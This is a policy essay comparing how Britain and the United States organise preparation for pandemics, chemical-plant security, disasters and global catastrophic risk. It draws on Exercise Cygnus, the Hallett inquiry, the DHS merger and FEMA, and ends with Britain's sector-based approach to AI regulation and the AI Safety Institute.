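From 2005, British officials consistently ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his first-day briefing put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year and the deaths in a "reasonable worst case" at 750,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one flu pandemic during a five-year parliament is about 14%.

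The 3% came from the three flu pandemics of the 20th century. According to estimates in Hallett's report, they killed about 270,000 people in Britain, an average of 2,700 a year over the century. That is more than the 1,800 or so who died on British roads each year before Covid-19. Road deaths vary little from year to year, however, while 228,000 of the flu deaths came in the pandemic that began in 1918.

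The weakness was officials' assumptions about every other disease. The national risk assessment used one bad but plausible scenario to describe each danger, and it had two for human infections.

| 2019 scenario | Deaths | People ill or otherwise harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 820,000 | 32.8 million |
| Any other new infectious disease | 200 | 2,000 |

The smaller scenario was modelled on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. People with SARS rarely spread it before they had symptoms, so health workers could find and isolate them. Under the risk assessment, a new disease would in effect either be influenza or stay small, so nobody had to plan for a coronavirus that spread like influenza.

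Public Health England, the agency that then handled outbreaks, therefore expected to test and trace a few hundred people at most. Hospitals in England had eight specialist beds for dangerous airborne infections under a programme set up after the Ebola epidemic. The risk assessments repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS, but the government never provided it when the Inquiry asked, and Hallett was not satisfied that it had existed.

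Hammond defended the single scenario. She said nobody can plan for everything, that officials meant to build capabilities they could adapt, and that her secretariat lacked the staff to work through several pandemic scenarios. Hallett accepted that it would be unreasonable to expect full readiness for an unknown disease on the scale of Covid-19. But she rejected the claim that it was unforeseeable. SARS and a related disease, MERS, had shown what coronaviruses could do, and British scientists had already called them a "clear and present danger".

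Hallett's argument is more convincing, because planners could have prepared without predicting the virus. They needed only to ask what they would do if a disease spread as widely as influenza and no drug or vaccine worked against it. The answer includes mass testing and quarantine, whatever the microbe is.

### Exercise Cygnus and the work that stopped

In October 2016 more than 950 people from the health service, 13 government departments, the devolved governments, local emergency groups and six prisons took part in a three-day exercise called Cygnus. It began in the seventh week of an imaginary flu pandemic that might infect half the population and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. Ministers and officials held four mock meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

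The exercise report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but social care would have needed far more support to take them. Many participants relied on memories of the mild swine flu of 2009 instead of consulting the plans. Because the scenario began so late, nobody could practise stopping the virus from spreading.

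Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise held eight months earlier, had come closer to the real event. It simulated 50 cases of MERS in England, and participants asked how South Korea had contained its 2015 outbreak by quarantining about 17,000 people. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing on the Korean experience and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and officials completed neither the briefing nor the comparison.

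After Cygnus, ministers set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board under the Cabinet Office and the health department. In August 2017 Hammond warned that the health department had not given the board's programme enough resources. By April 2018 the programme's deadline had slipped by a year.

The government then began preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal, which could have interrupted supplies of food, fuel and medicine. This work, called Operation Yellowhammer, drew officials away from pandemic planning in London and the devolved governments, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*. The Readiness Board did not meet for a year from November 2018. Its first meeting of 2020 was on 23 January, when the new virus was already spreading in China.

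Brexit cannot explain all of the delay, since Hammond's warning came well before the no-deal effort reached its height. Hancock told the Inquiry that no-deal planning also helped, because its work on medicine supplies kept hospitals from running out of intensive-care drugs in the first wave. But unlike pandemic planning, no-deal planning had a fixed date and the prime minister's attention, so officials responsible for both were always likely to put it first.

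Hancock said that hearing about the Board had reassured him because it meant there was "a resourced structure" to do the work. There were many such structures. The health department already ran a separate flu programme that overlapped with the Board, and Public Health England had its own teams for planning, training and exercises. Inquiry staff drew charts of all the bodies involved, which lawyers and witnesses called the "spaghetti diagrams". Even so, the system had gaps at the local level. Local directors of public health did not routinely sit on the forums that planned for emergencies in their areas, and the association representing local councils did not learn until 2022 that Exercise Alice had taken place.

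### What the government accepted

Hallett made ten recommendations in July 2024 and said they had to work together. They apply to what she called whole-system emergencies, which affect all of society and involve every level of government. The UK Government (2025) broadly agreed the following January but rejected or softened several of the most important recommendations.

| Recommendation | Government's answer |
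|---|---|
| Abolish lead departments for whole-system emergencies and put the Cabinet Office in charge of preparation | Kept lead departments; gave the Cabinet Office a larger role in preparation and leadership of the response to a catastrophe |
| Create one ministerial committee, chaired by the prime minister or deputy, with the health secretary as a member | Created in July 2024 with the health secretary as a member, but with a more junior cabinet minister in the chair |
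| Hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years | Scheduled one for 2025, but did not promise a three-year cycle |
| Publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six | Agreed to publish reports on the largest exercises, but said that each could take up to 12 months |
| Create an independent statutory body to assess preparedness and advise all four governments | Accepted the need for independent advice, but did not commit to a new body |

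Ministers kept lead departments because they wanted responsibility to stay with the people who understood each risk. This is reasonable because the Cabinet Office does not run hospitals or laboratories, and a central team that planned for every catastrophe would depend on specialists elsewhere. But there is also good evidence against the arrangement. An internal government review had found in 2022 that some departments were reluctant to take responsibility for unfamiliar crises and that the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up. In early 2020 the health department at first led the Covid response. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reported that Michael Gove, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, later said "too much was asked" of the department.

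Under the revised arrangement, the health department still writes most of the plan, and the Cabinet Office takes over if the emergency becomes a catastrophe. New plans for individual risks set out what should trigger the handover. The arrangement risks putting people in charge of a catastrophe who did not prepare for it.

Hallett had called the statutory body her most important recommendation, according to *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025). She wrote to Pat McFadden, the minister responsible, about the government's response (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*, 2025). In *CDL letter to Baroness Hallett* (2025), McFadden promised that a wider review of national resilience would consider how to bring in "further independent scrutiny".

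The case for an independent body rests on what happened after Cygnus. Officials had identified the main weaknesses three years before Covid-19, but nobody outside the government was responsible for checking whether they had been fixed. An independent body could have told parliament in 2019 that the Readiness Board had stopped meeting, although it could not have made ministers spend money.

### Exercise Pegasus

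Britain's next national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, ran on three days in September and October 2025. According to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th September 2025* (2025), a copy of the parliamentary record, every government department and the devolved governments were due to take part, and ministers called it the largest pandemic simulation in British history. The health department led the exercise with the UK Health Security Agency, which in 2021 had taken over Public Health England's work on outbreaks.

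The scenario corrected two faults of Cygnus. It replaced influenza with a new enterovirus, from a family of viruses that usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025). It also started with the first cases, which participants had to try to contain before moving on to a widespread epidemic.

Three weeks after the last of those days, Hallett published her second report, on governments' decisions during the pandemic. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reported her conclusion that the failure to act sooner could have cost more than 20,000 lives. She also found that "misleading assurances" from the health department had contributed to the delay. This gives some reason for concern about Pegasus, because the same department led the exercise and had the most to lose from a bad result. The government had planned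 to include a team of critics to challenge current arrangements, which should reduce that problem if the critics were free to publish their findings.

In March 2026 Britain's health department replaced its 2011 influenza strategy with a broader pandemic strategy that drew on early findings from Pegasus and came with about £1 billion for health protection, according to HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*. Health officials have also been preparing separate response plans for diseases spread through the air, through food and water, through blood and sex, by touch, and by insects. This wider coverage is the clearest change since 2019, when the strategy covered only influenza.

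The reporting has been slower. According to Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*, a minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that a final phase, on recovery, would follow in the summer and a full report in the winter. On that timetable, the public would wait more than a year after the three main exercise days to learn what went wrong. If both limits run from the recovery phase, the report would meet the government's 12-month limit but probably not Hallett's three-month limit. The health department kept its lead role throughout.

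### The White House office

The American counterpart of the Cabinet Office's secretariat has been a series of small White House teams. Critics have objected that these teams had no power over the departments they coordinated and that each president could rearrange them.

President Obama appointed a temporary Ebola coordinator in October 2014, when the epidemic in West Africa reached the United States. His National Security Council (NSC) staff, which advises the president and coordinates departments, later gained a permanent directorate for global health security and biodefense. Its officials watched for outbreaks abroad and made sure the health, defence and foreign-aid agencies responded together. They also wrote a "playbook" of questions a government should ask in the first days of an outbreak.

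The directorate remained in place when Donald Trump took office in 2017. In May 2018 his new national security adviser, John Bolton, merged it with the teams responsible for arms control and weapons of mass destruction. Its head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left and had no direct successor. Some of his staff moved to the new directorate, which covered nuclear proliferation and epidemics.

President Biden restored a separate directorate on his first day in office, in January 2021. Congress wanted a body that would outlast his presidency, and in December 2022 it created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by law. The office advises the president, coordinates agencies and reports to Congress on gaps in preparedness. It opened in summer 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a doctor and retired air force general. The law allows it up to 25 employees.

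The office still exists by law, but Trump did not appoint a successor to Friedrichs after returning in January 2025, and within months it had almost no staff. Gerald Parker, a veterinarian and former health official, took charge of biosecurity and pandemic response at the NSC instead, but he left in July. By then the administration had also sharply cut the NSC's staff. The administration's 2026 rules on dangerous research and synthetic DNA do not establish who would coordinate the government during an epidemic.

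### The CDC and the preparedness arm

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) leads the federal medical response to a pandemic. Within HHS, the CDC tracks diseases, develops early tests, advises the public and gives money to state health departments. Another part of HHS, ASPR, manages emergency medical teams and the national stockpile of drugs and equipment. It also pays companies to develop vaccines and treatments, and gives money to hospitals. Congress created ASPR in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, to put one senior health official in charge of emergencies.

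The division of responsibilities between the CDC and ASPR has changed several times. The stockpile belonged to the CDC until 2018, when ASPR took it over. In 2022 HHS turned ASPR from a staff office into an agency with the same rank as the CDC. In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that he would move ASPR into the CDC as part of a plan to cut about 10,000 jobs from the department.

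The division caused trouble in early 2020, when the government flew Americans home from Wuhan and housed the first of them at an air base in California. Staff from the CDC, ASPR and a third HHS agency, which normally helps citizens returning from abroad, could not agree on who was in charge or on whether the operation was an evacuation or a repatriation. The GAO later found that the confusion had put the returning travellers, the staff and people living nearby at risk. HHS's plans for bringing citizens home had not covered quarantine.

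HHS already knew that its authority was unclear. Between January and August 2019 it ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a new flu virus from China that killed 586,000 Americans. The draft of HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings* lists problems with the laws that assign the department to lead the response, and reports that the government had set aside too little money for a severe flu pandemic. It was also unclear whether states could redirect their existing federal grants. Before Covid-19 appeared, Britain and the United States had both tested a health ministry's leadership in a simulated flu pandemic and found it inadequate.

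In January 2022 the GAO put HHS's leadership of public health emergencies on its "high-risk list" of federal programmes that are especially vulnerable to failure or need major reform. It said that for more than a decade HHS had failed to set clear roles, collect complete data, communicate consistently, and understand what its state and local partners could do. HHS had not carried out 72 of the 115 recommendations the GAO had made on these subjects since 2007.

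Merging ASPR with the CDC could settle who is in charge of an operation like the one at the air base. It would do less to address the GAO's other complaints, which concern data, communication and relations with the states. A merger also risks mission displacement, since the CDC's larger everyday work on chronic disease, vaccination and food poisoning could crowd out the stockpile. During an emergency, the response might instead crowd out the everyday work. Keeping ASPR separate protects preparation for rare events, as the multitask model would suggest, but leads to disputes over who is in charge.

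### Did closing the White House office make Covid-19 worse?

Beth Cameron, who had run the directorate under Obama, made the best-known case against the merger in the *Washington Post* article *I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it* (2020). She wrote that the directorate's job was to notice an outbreak early and get the whole government to act. Without it, she argued, nobody in the White House was clearly in charge when the coronavirus emerged, and the country lost valuable time. She conceded that nobody could measure the full effect of the merger.

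Tim Morrison, who led the merged directorate for its first year, replied in the same newspaper with *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office* (2020). He said the NSC had grown too large and the three teams belonged together, because the same experts are useful against natural epidemics and biological weapons. He added that later staff cuts had spared the biodefense officials, and that Trump had issued a national biodefense strategy in 2018 that made the health secretary responsible for coordinating the agencies. Bolton also said global health had remained a priority.

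The events of January 2020 support part of Morrison's case, because the White House was warned about the outbreak. The head of the CDC learned of it from his Chinese counterpart in the first days of the month and told the health secretary, who told the NSC. NSC staff were meeting other agencies about the virus by mid-January, and the deputy national security adviser, Matthew Pottinger, pressed for the restrictions on travel from China that Trump announced on 31 January.

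Cameron's case is stronger for February. The CDC sent state laboratories a test that many of them could not get to work, while federal rules made it hard for other laboratories to use their own. The FDA did not relax those rules until 29 February, when South Korea was already testing more than 10,000 people a day. A White House official working only on pandemics might have seen that the problem involved both the CDC and the FDA, and called in commercial laboratories sooner. But both agencies belonged to HHS, and the health secretary already had the authority to resolve the problem.

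A fully staffed directorate would still have reported to President Trump, and no adviser could have forced him to act on unwelcome advice. Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in March 2020 that he had wanted to play the virus down.

The merger therefore plausibly slowed the government's work on testing somewhat, but there is no good evidence that it caused a large share of American deaths, and no way to test what would have happened in 2020 with the old office in place. Britain also did badly after losing its ministerial committee before the pandemic, but it had a flawed plan and too little capacity to test as well, so the comparison doesn't settle the question. The American history does show that a coordinating office whose value depends on the president's attention is easy to neglect between epidemics, even after Congress has written it into law.

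### What the rankings missed

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security group, produced the Global Health Security Index with Johns Hopkins University and the research arm of *The Economist*. Researchers asked 140 questions about each country, such as whether it had a national plan, a laboratory network or a law on emergency powers. The United States scored 83.5 out of 100 and Britain 77.9. New Zealand, which kept Covid-19 out for most of the pandemic's first two years, came 35th with 54.

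In a 2022 study in *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared such scores with results in 177 countries. After adjusting for differences such as age, they found no meaningful link between a country's preparedness score and either its infection rate or the share of infected people who died. Countries whose people trusted the government and one another did have fewer infections and, among richer countries with vaccines, higher vaccination rates. This is a correlation, and people may trust a government more because it has governed well.

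Other researchers think the index has been judged too harshly. A country with good laboratories finds more of its cases and records more of its deaths, so it looks worse than a country that misses them. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues tried to remove this bias in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023 by using estimates of all excess deaths and adjusting for the age of each population. On that measure, countries with higher scores tended to lose fewer people, although the United States remained a striking exception. Jennifer Nuzzo, a co-author, had helped lead work on the index, but the adjustment is reasonable in itself.

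The two findings are consistent with the view that laboratories, beds and trained staff help, but that a high score does not guarantee that leaders will use them in time. Countries could answer many of the index's questions by producing a document. Britain had an influenza strategy to show, but according to Hallett the government virtually abandoned it when it first encountered the pandemic.

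## Homeland Security: everyday agencies under a security department

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States moved 22 federal agencies, with about 180,000 employees, into a new Department of Homeland Security (DHS). President Bush signed the law in November 2002, and most of the agencies moved the following March. The department's main purpose was to prevent another attack, but many of its agencies had spent most of their time on other work. The Coast Guard rescued boaters and inspected ships, and FEMA helped states recover from floods and hurricanes.

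### The alternatives to a department

Before the 9/11 attacks, the CIA and the FBI each held information that might have exposed some of the hijackers, but they failed to share it. In *The Disaster after 9/11*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (2006) describes the political scientist Charles Wise's classification of three ways to make such agencies work together.

Bush first tried to coordinate homeland security from the White House. In October 2001 he appointed Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania, to run an Office of Homeland Security with about 50 professional staff. The agencies stayed where they were, and Ridge's job was to tell them what the president wanted and check that they did it. Perrow thought this was the most promising arrangement because it was fast and flexible and did not try to run very different agencies from one headquarters. But it depended on the president's support,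 as the White House pandemic offices later did, and Ridge soon complained that he had to clear everything with the chief of staff.

The second option was a coordinator who would still work in the president's own office, but whose post and powers Congress would establish by law. A commission chaired by James Gilmore, the governor of Virginia, had proposed this in December 2000. Because 88 committees and subcommittees shared oversight of counter-terrorism, the commission also wanted one strong committee in each chamber to take charge of it. The committee chairs had little reason to give up their power, and the proposal failed.

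The third option was a new department, which Senator Joseph Lieberman put into a bill. Bush opposed it until mid-2002, then proposed a department with even more agencies, but without the FBI or the CIA. The CDC also stayed out, although it had struggled to find the right people at the FBI during the anthrax attacks. One CDC official got through only because she had befriended an agent at an unrelated conference a year earlier. Perrow's remedy for such problems was frequent joint exercises and meetings, which do not require anyone to change departments.

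### Who gained control

According to Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser whom Perrow cites, Bush changed his mind because Lieberman's bill had strong support in both chambers. Clarke said the White House did not want the main law passed in response to the attacks to carry the name of the Democrat who had run for vice president in 2000.

Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, agree that Bush wanted to avoid a defeat in Congress, but they think his more important reason was to weaken environmental and safety enforcement without the resistance that open cuts would meet. A president can do this by moving the enforcers into a security department, giving them new security duties and refusing them extra money, so that their managers must take people and equipment from the old work. In this theory, the merger served domestic goals unrelated to terrorism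 and made homeland security worse.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The White House insisted that the merger add nothing to federal spending. It moved the whole Coast Guard, including its authority over pollution, against Ridge's initial advice, while much of the customs service's authority over revenue stayed at the Treasury. It also tried to free the department from civil service and union rules, which had little to do with terrorism. But a president in a hurry to outdo Lieberman might have made the same choices for simpler reasons.

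Perrow thought Congress had gained the most, though he conceded that the outcome was not clear-cut. Its committees kept their power over the agencies, and Ridge and his top assistants testified 160 times in the department's first year. Senators from small states also protected a grant formula that gave Wyoming $61 per person for security and New York $25.

FEMA's disaster payments can be used to test these claims. *The Impact of FEMA Reorganization* (Coyne, Leeson and Sobel 2009) reports that before the merger, states with members on the House committees overseeing FEMA tended to receive more money per disaster. That advantage disappeared after the merger, because so many committees oversaw the department that none had much influence over FEMA. The president still decided which events counted as disasters, and politics still affected those decisions. The post-merger data cover only 2003 to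 2005, but they suggest that Congress could keep all its committees and still lose influence to the president.

### The Coast Guard's older work

Safety and environmental work once took up more than half of the Coast Guard's operational hours. In *Running Aground*, Cuéllar (2007) collected figures on what happened to that work after the September 11 attacks.

| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
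| Ship, boat and aircraft hours on marine safety | Down 43% | From before the attacks to the year ending March 2003 |
| Ship, boat and aircraft hours on environmental protection | Down 64% | From before the attacks to the year ending March 2003 |
| Spending on environmental protection | From over $250 million a year to under $150 million | 2001 to 2005 |
| New safety and environmental rules with large economic effects | From about one a year to none | 1995–2002 compared with the first four years in DHS |

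The merger cannot have caused the falls in hours, because the Coast Guard joined DHS only in March 2003, the last month of the period. The service had taken on port security and ship escorts soon after the attacks. In Pittsburgh, where it helps control traffic on the Ohio River, security grew from 10% to 50% of its activity, according to Perrow. With the same fleet and new duties, the Coast Guard would have had to choose between security and its other work in any department.

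The gap in rule-making is better evidence that the merger did harm. If major rules had kept appearing at random at an average of one a year, the chance of none in four years would have been about 2% (e⁻⁴). The Bush administration's dislike of regulation doesn't fully explain the gap, because the old rate had continued during its first two years. When the Coast Guard postponed a rule on oil spills, its representatives blamed its counterterrorism workload. However, rules take years to write, so some of the delay may have begun before the merger.

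Official figures give only weak evidence of a recovery. For the 2005 financial year, the Coast Guard reported slight increases in hours on some non-security work, such as fisheries enforcement. Government auditors left marine safety and environmental protection out of that analysis because, they said, this work made little use of ships and aircraft. Cuéllar doubted that explanation, since the work depends on inspections. If the auditors were right, ship and aircraft hours were always a poor measure of this work, and the falls of 43% and 64% overstate the loss. The fisheries results are also weak evidence, because the Coast Guard measured compliance only on the vessels it boarded. It could therefore report better compliance while boarding fewer boats and missing more illegal fishing.

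Members of Congress had expected trouble, and a House committee voted to keep the Coast Guard out of DHS. The final law included clauses to protect the Coast Guard's older missions, but the secretary could still shift its effort towards security. Cuéllar proposed closer oversight by Congress and an office inside DHS, staffed mainly by career officials, to watch over environmental and safety work. He did not want to reverse the merger because that would have caused further disruption.

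### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

FEMA had changed direction before. Under President Reagan it concentrated on preparing for nuclear attack. It was still an independent agency in 1992, when its slow response to Hurricane Andrew in Florida brought calls to abolish it. President Clinton then appointed James Lee Witt, who had run emergency services in Arkansas, and FEMA earned wide respect for its handling of natural disasters.

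Before the merger, scholars at the Brookings Institution predicted that FEMA would become better at responding to terrorism and worse at responding to natural disasters, as staff turned their attention to other tasks. Coyne and colleagues recount that Michael Brown, who ran the agency from 2003, promised a faster and more efficient "FEMA on steroids".

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005. Levees failed, water covered most of New Orleans, and more than 1,300 people died across the region. Tens of thousands waited for days in the city's stadium and convention centre with little food, water or medical care. Three days after the storm, Brown said on television that he had only just learned about the people in the convention centre. FEMA had rehearsed a similar hurricane in 2004 but had not finished the resulting plans.

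Many critics blamed the failure on FEMA's place in DHS. Successive secretaries had moved money and preparedness work to other parts of the department. Perrow thought that the emphasis on terrorism and the administration's inattention to natural disasters plausibly explained much of the failure. Others blamed Brown, who had little background in emergency management when he joined FEMA in 2001. Cuéllar points to FEMA's base budget, which was already shrinking before the storm. But the Coast Guard, which was also in DHS and had a stretched budget, rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans.

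Other hurricanes give some support to the view that Brown was to blame. FEMA failed in Hurricane Andrew as an independent agency under an inexperienced director, then did well under Witt while still independent. It won praise for its response to Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when it was part of DHS and led by a former head of Florida's emergency agency. Hurricane Maria in 2017 doesn't fit the pattern, because FEMA had an experienced leader but ran short of supplies in Puerto Rico after earlier hurricanes that season had drawn down its stocks. The explanations also overlap, because an agency deep inside a large department may find it harder to attract good leaders and defend its budget.

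In October 2006 Congress passed a law that kept FEMA in DHS but returned most preparedness work to the agency, limited the secretary's power to take functions away from it, and required its head to have experience in emergency management. The law also made the head the president's principal adviser on emergency management. Changes were slower in law enforcement, where the homeland security and justice departments share the job of supporting local police after a disaster, according to *Taking Confusion Out of Crisis* (Yesnik, 2013). The argument about structure was still going on in 2025, when President Trump, who had talked of getting rid of FEMA, set up a council to review it, and members of both parties in the House proposed making it independent again.

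### Chemical plants: one regulator for accidents, another for attacks

American law treats accidental and deliberate chemical releases separately, although chlorine leaking from a tank is just as dangerous whether a valve has corroded or someone has opened it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires sites with hazardous chemicals to prevent accidental releases and limit their effects. DLA Piper's *EPA proposes revisions to the prescriptive Risk Management Program* (2026) describes the programme that sets these requirements as one of the agency's main tools. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, part of the Labor Department, sets process safety rules to protect workers. From 2007, DHS covered attacks through the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards.

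More than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a US site that uses high-risk chemicals, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026). Under the DHS programme, a site had to report holding more than a set quantity of any of about 300 listed chemicals. Officials then judged whether terrorists could use the site to cause serious harm. By 2023 they had found that about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities posed this risk. Each of these wrote a plan to meet 18 security standards for things such as fences, entry and computer systems. Inspectors were to visit every two years and could order corrections.

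The sites also had to vet staff and unescorted visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot search themselves. When the programme ended, it was continuously vetting about 500,000 people. GAO found that this vetting cost about $500,000 a year, or roughly a dollar per person.

By the end of 2011, the programme's staff had approved none of the more than 4,000 security plans that companies had submitted, a congressman complained in The Washington Times (2012). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the programme, was later carrying out 160 inspections a month and found security gaps in more than a third of them, according to HSToday's *CFATS Expiration*. CISA also claimed that the programme had improved security at high-risk sites by an average of nearly 60%. That number deserves caution because GAO had earlier found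 that the department's performance measure did not show how far inspected security measures reduced a site's vulnerability.

The April 2013 explosion in the town of West, Texas, shows how hard it is to tell an accident from an attack. A fire at a fertiliser business set off a store of ammonium nitrate, killing 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. The EPA's accident programme covered the site's ammonia but not its ammonium nitrate. Security rules required the owner to report the ammonium nitrate to DHS, but the owner had not done so. In 2016 federal investigators concluded that someone had started the fire deliberately, but they did not identify a culprit, and others dispute the finding.

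Local responders can also lack information that the security regulator has. GAO found that more than 200 chemicals on the DHS list might fall outside the rules for reporting companies' chemical stocks, according to HSToday's *DHS Should Take Actions to Measure Reduction in Chemical Facility Vulnerability*. A fire crew might therefore arrive without knowing which chemicals a facility held.

In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years, but a motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate, and the programme's authority expired on 28 July (Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023)). Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill. He objected that the rules favoured big companies that could afford compliance staff and duplicated other agencies' work, Chemistry World reported. He also argued that before the government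 got involved, companies protected their plants because they had to insure them, according to ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024).

Insurance gives a company a reason to guard a $100 million plant, but the insurer's interest stops at the policy limit, and a toxic cloud over a city could do far more damage than that. This is the underdeterrence that Wiener describes. The complaint about duplication may apply to some fences and alarms, but not to the watchlist, because no company can check its staff against the list without the government's help.

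The programme had still not returned in mid-November 2026, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. Companies decide how much security they need, and CISA can offer only voluntary help. The number of CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 in the 2024 financial year to 52 in 2025, so the agency has dropped most on-site assessments. In September 2026 GAO recommended that CISA offer voluntary watchlist checks. DHS rejected the recommendation, although CISA officials had called the lack of checks a significant risk. The officials also pointed to practical problems, including privacy and not knowing how many companies might ask for the checks.

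The accident rules may become weaker too. In February 2026 the EPA proposed to roll back much of a 2024 rule, including provisions on studying safer technologies (EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026)). The agency wants to reduce costs and avoid duplicating the Labor Department's rules (AIHA's *EPA Proposes to Amend Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026)). In August lawyers at Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026)). The provisions on safer technology also matter for security, because a waterworks that replaces chlorine gas with liquid bleach no longer has tanks of gas that could leak through a corroded valve or be released by a saboteur.

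### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

In December 2022 Congress gave DHS a much broader task. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters had proposed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act because separate agencies were handling the largest threats with different priorities and resources. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2022) noted that nobody had made a coordinated, government-wide assessment of those threats.

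The law, now in the U.S. Code, requires the homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA to coordinate that assessment with officials across the government, including the national security adviser and the health, energy and defence departments. DHS had one year to send Congress its first report and must send another every ten years. Each report must include experts' estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years and of the most worrying individual threats, where feasible and credible. DHS must also add a strategy for catastrophes to each of the federal government's main emergency plans. The strategy must explain how people would get basic necessities if several kinds of infrastructure failed for a long time.

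The research organisation RAND prepared the first assessment for the department. It came out at the end of October, ten months after the deadline. RAND (2024) examined AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each threat, RAND discussed the causes, the uncertainties and possible ways to reduce the risk, and estimated likelihood and consequences where it could.

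Emergency planners have done little in public to follow it up. FEMA's national preparedness report for 2024 covered only domestic emergency management and referred readers to intelligence and homeland security documents for other threats (FEMA, 2024). *Improving Assessments in Emergency Management* reviewed the risk assessments that state and local emergency managers use and recommended giving them more tools and guidance on emerging risks (Barnosky, Lauland and colleagues, 2024). The catastrophe strategy that the Act requires did not appear to be public by late November 2026.

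The next full assessment is not due until December 2033, a long wait for a subject that includes AI. The assessment and strategy provisions also give DHS no power to change what other departments do. DHS can plan how to feed people after a nuclear war or a power grid failure, but other agencies do most of the work to prevent those disasters.

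## AI in Britain: a security institute beside existing regulators

In March 2023 the British government chose to have existing regulators oversee AI in their own fields instead of creating a new regulator. It asked them to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to challenge a decision and have it put right. The principles had no legal force, so regulators could apply them only through powers they already had. Ministers reasoned that the danger of an AI system depends mostly on its use. The same technique can sort holiday photographs or look for tumours on a scan, and a medical regulator knows more about scans than a general AI office would. Ministers also feared that a new law would slow a young industry.

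This plan gave nobody the job of examining a general-purpose model before companies built products on it. In November 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak created the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its scientists might, for example, measure how far a model can help a novice break into a computer network, or try to get past the safeguards that make it refuse to help. The institute is a research organisation inside a government department. It has no statutory powers and tests unreleased models by agreement with the companies.

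### What the regulators can do

Most everyday harms from AI go to regulators that already dealt with the same harms from other causes.

| Field | Regulator | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Information Commission, still known as the ICO | Audit an organisation; order it to stop using personal data unlawfully; fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Online harm | Ofcom | Demand information; fine a service up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher; ask a court to block it |
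| Finance | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | License firms, restrict their business, fine them without limit and make them compensate customers |
| Medical devices | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Require registration; restrict or recall unsafe devices; prosecute |
| Competition and consumer protection | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Block mergers; set conduct rules for the most powerful digital firms; fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law |
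| Discrimination | Equality and Human Rights Commission | Investigate, demand a plan to end unlawful conduct, and support court cases, but not impose fines |

At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Four of them (the ICO, Ofcom, the FCA and the CMA) coordinate through a joint forum, and all four issued statements on personal AI agents in November 2026, when Meta launched one called Muse in Britain. The CMA said Meta had changed Muse's terms to make them fairer to consumers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The CMA used ordinary consumer law to get this change, which was to the contract rather than the underlying model.

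Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), objected that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. Medical devices are a partial exception, because all but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate before sale. For most other products, the law applies once an organisation starts using the system, and mainly to that organisation rather than the designer.

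Some fields have no clear regulator. According to Computer Weekly, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how technology affects society, warned that nobody comprehensively monitors recruitment and employment. An uneven network of regulators covers education and policing, and no regulator directly oversees much of what central government does. In its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee said it had heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black people.

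### From safety to security

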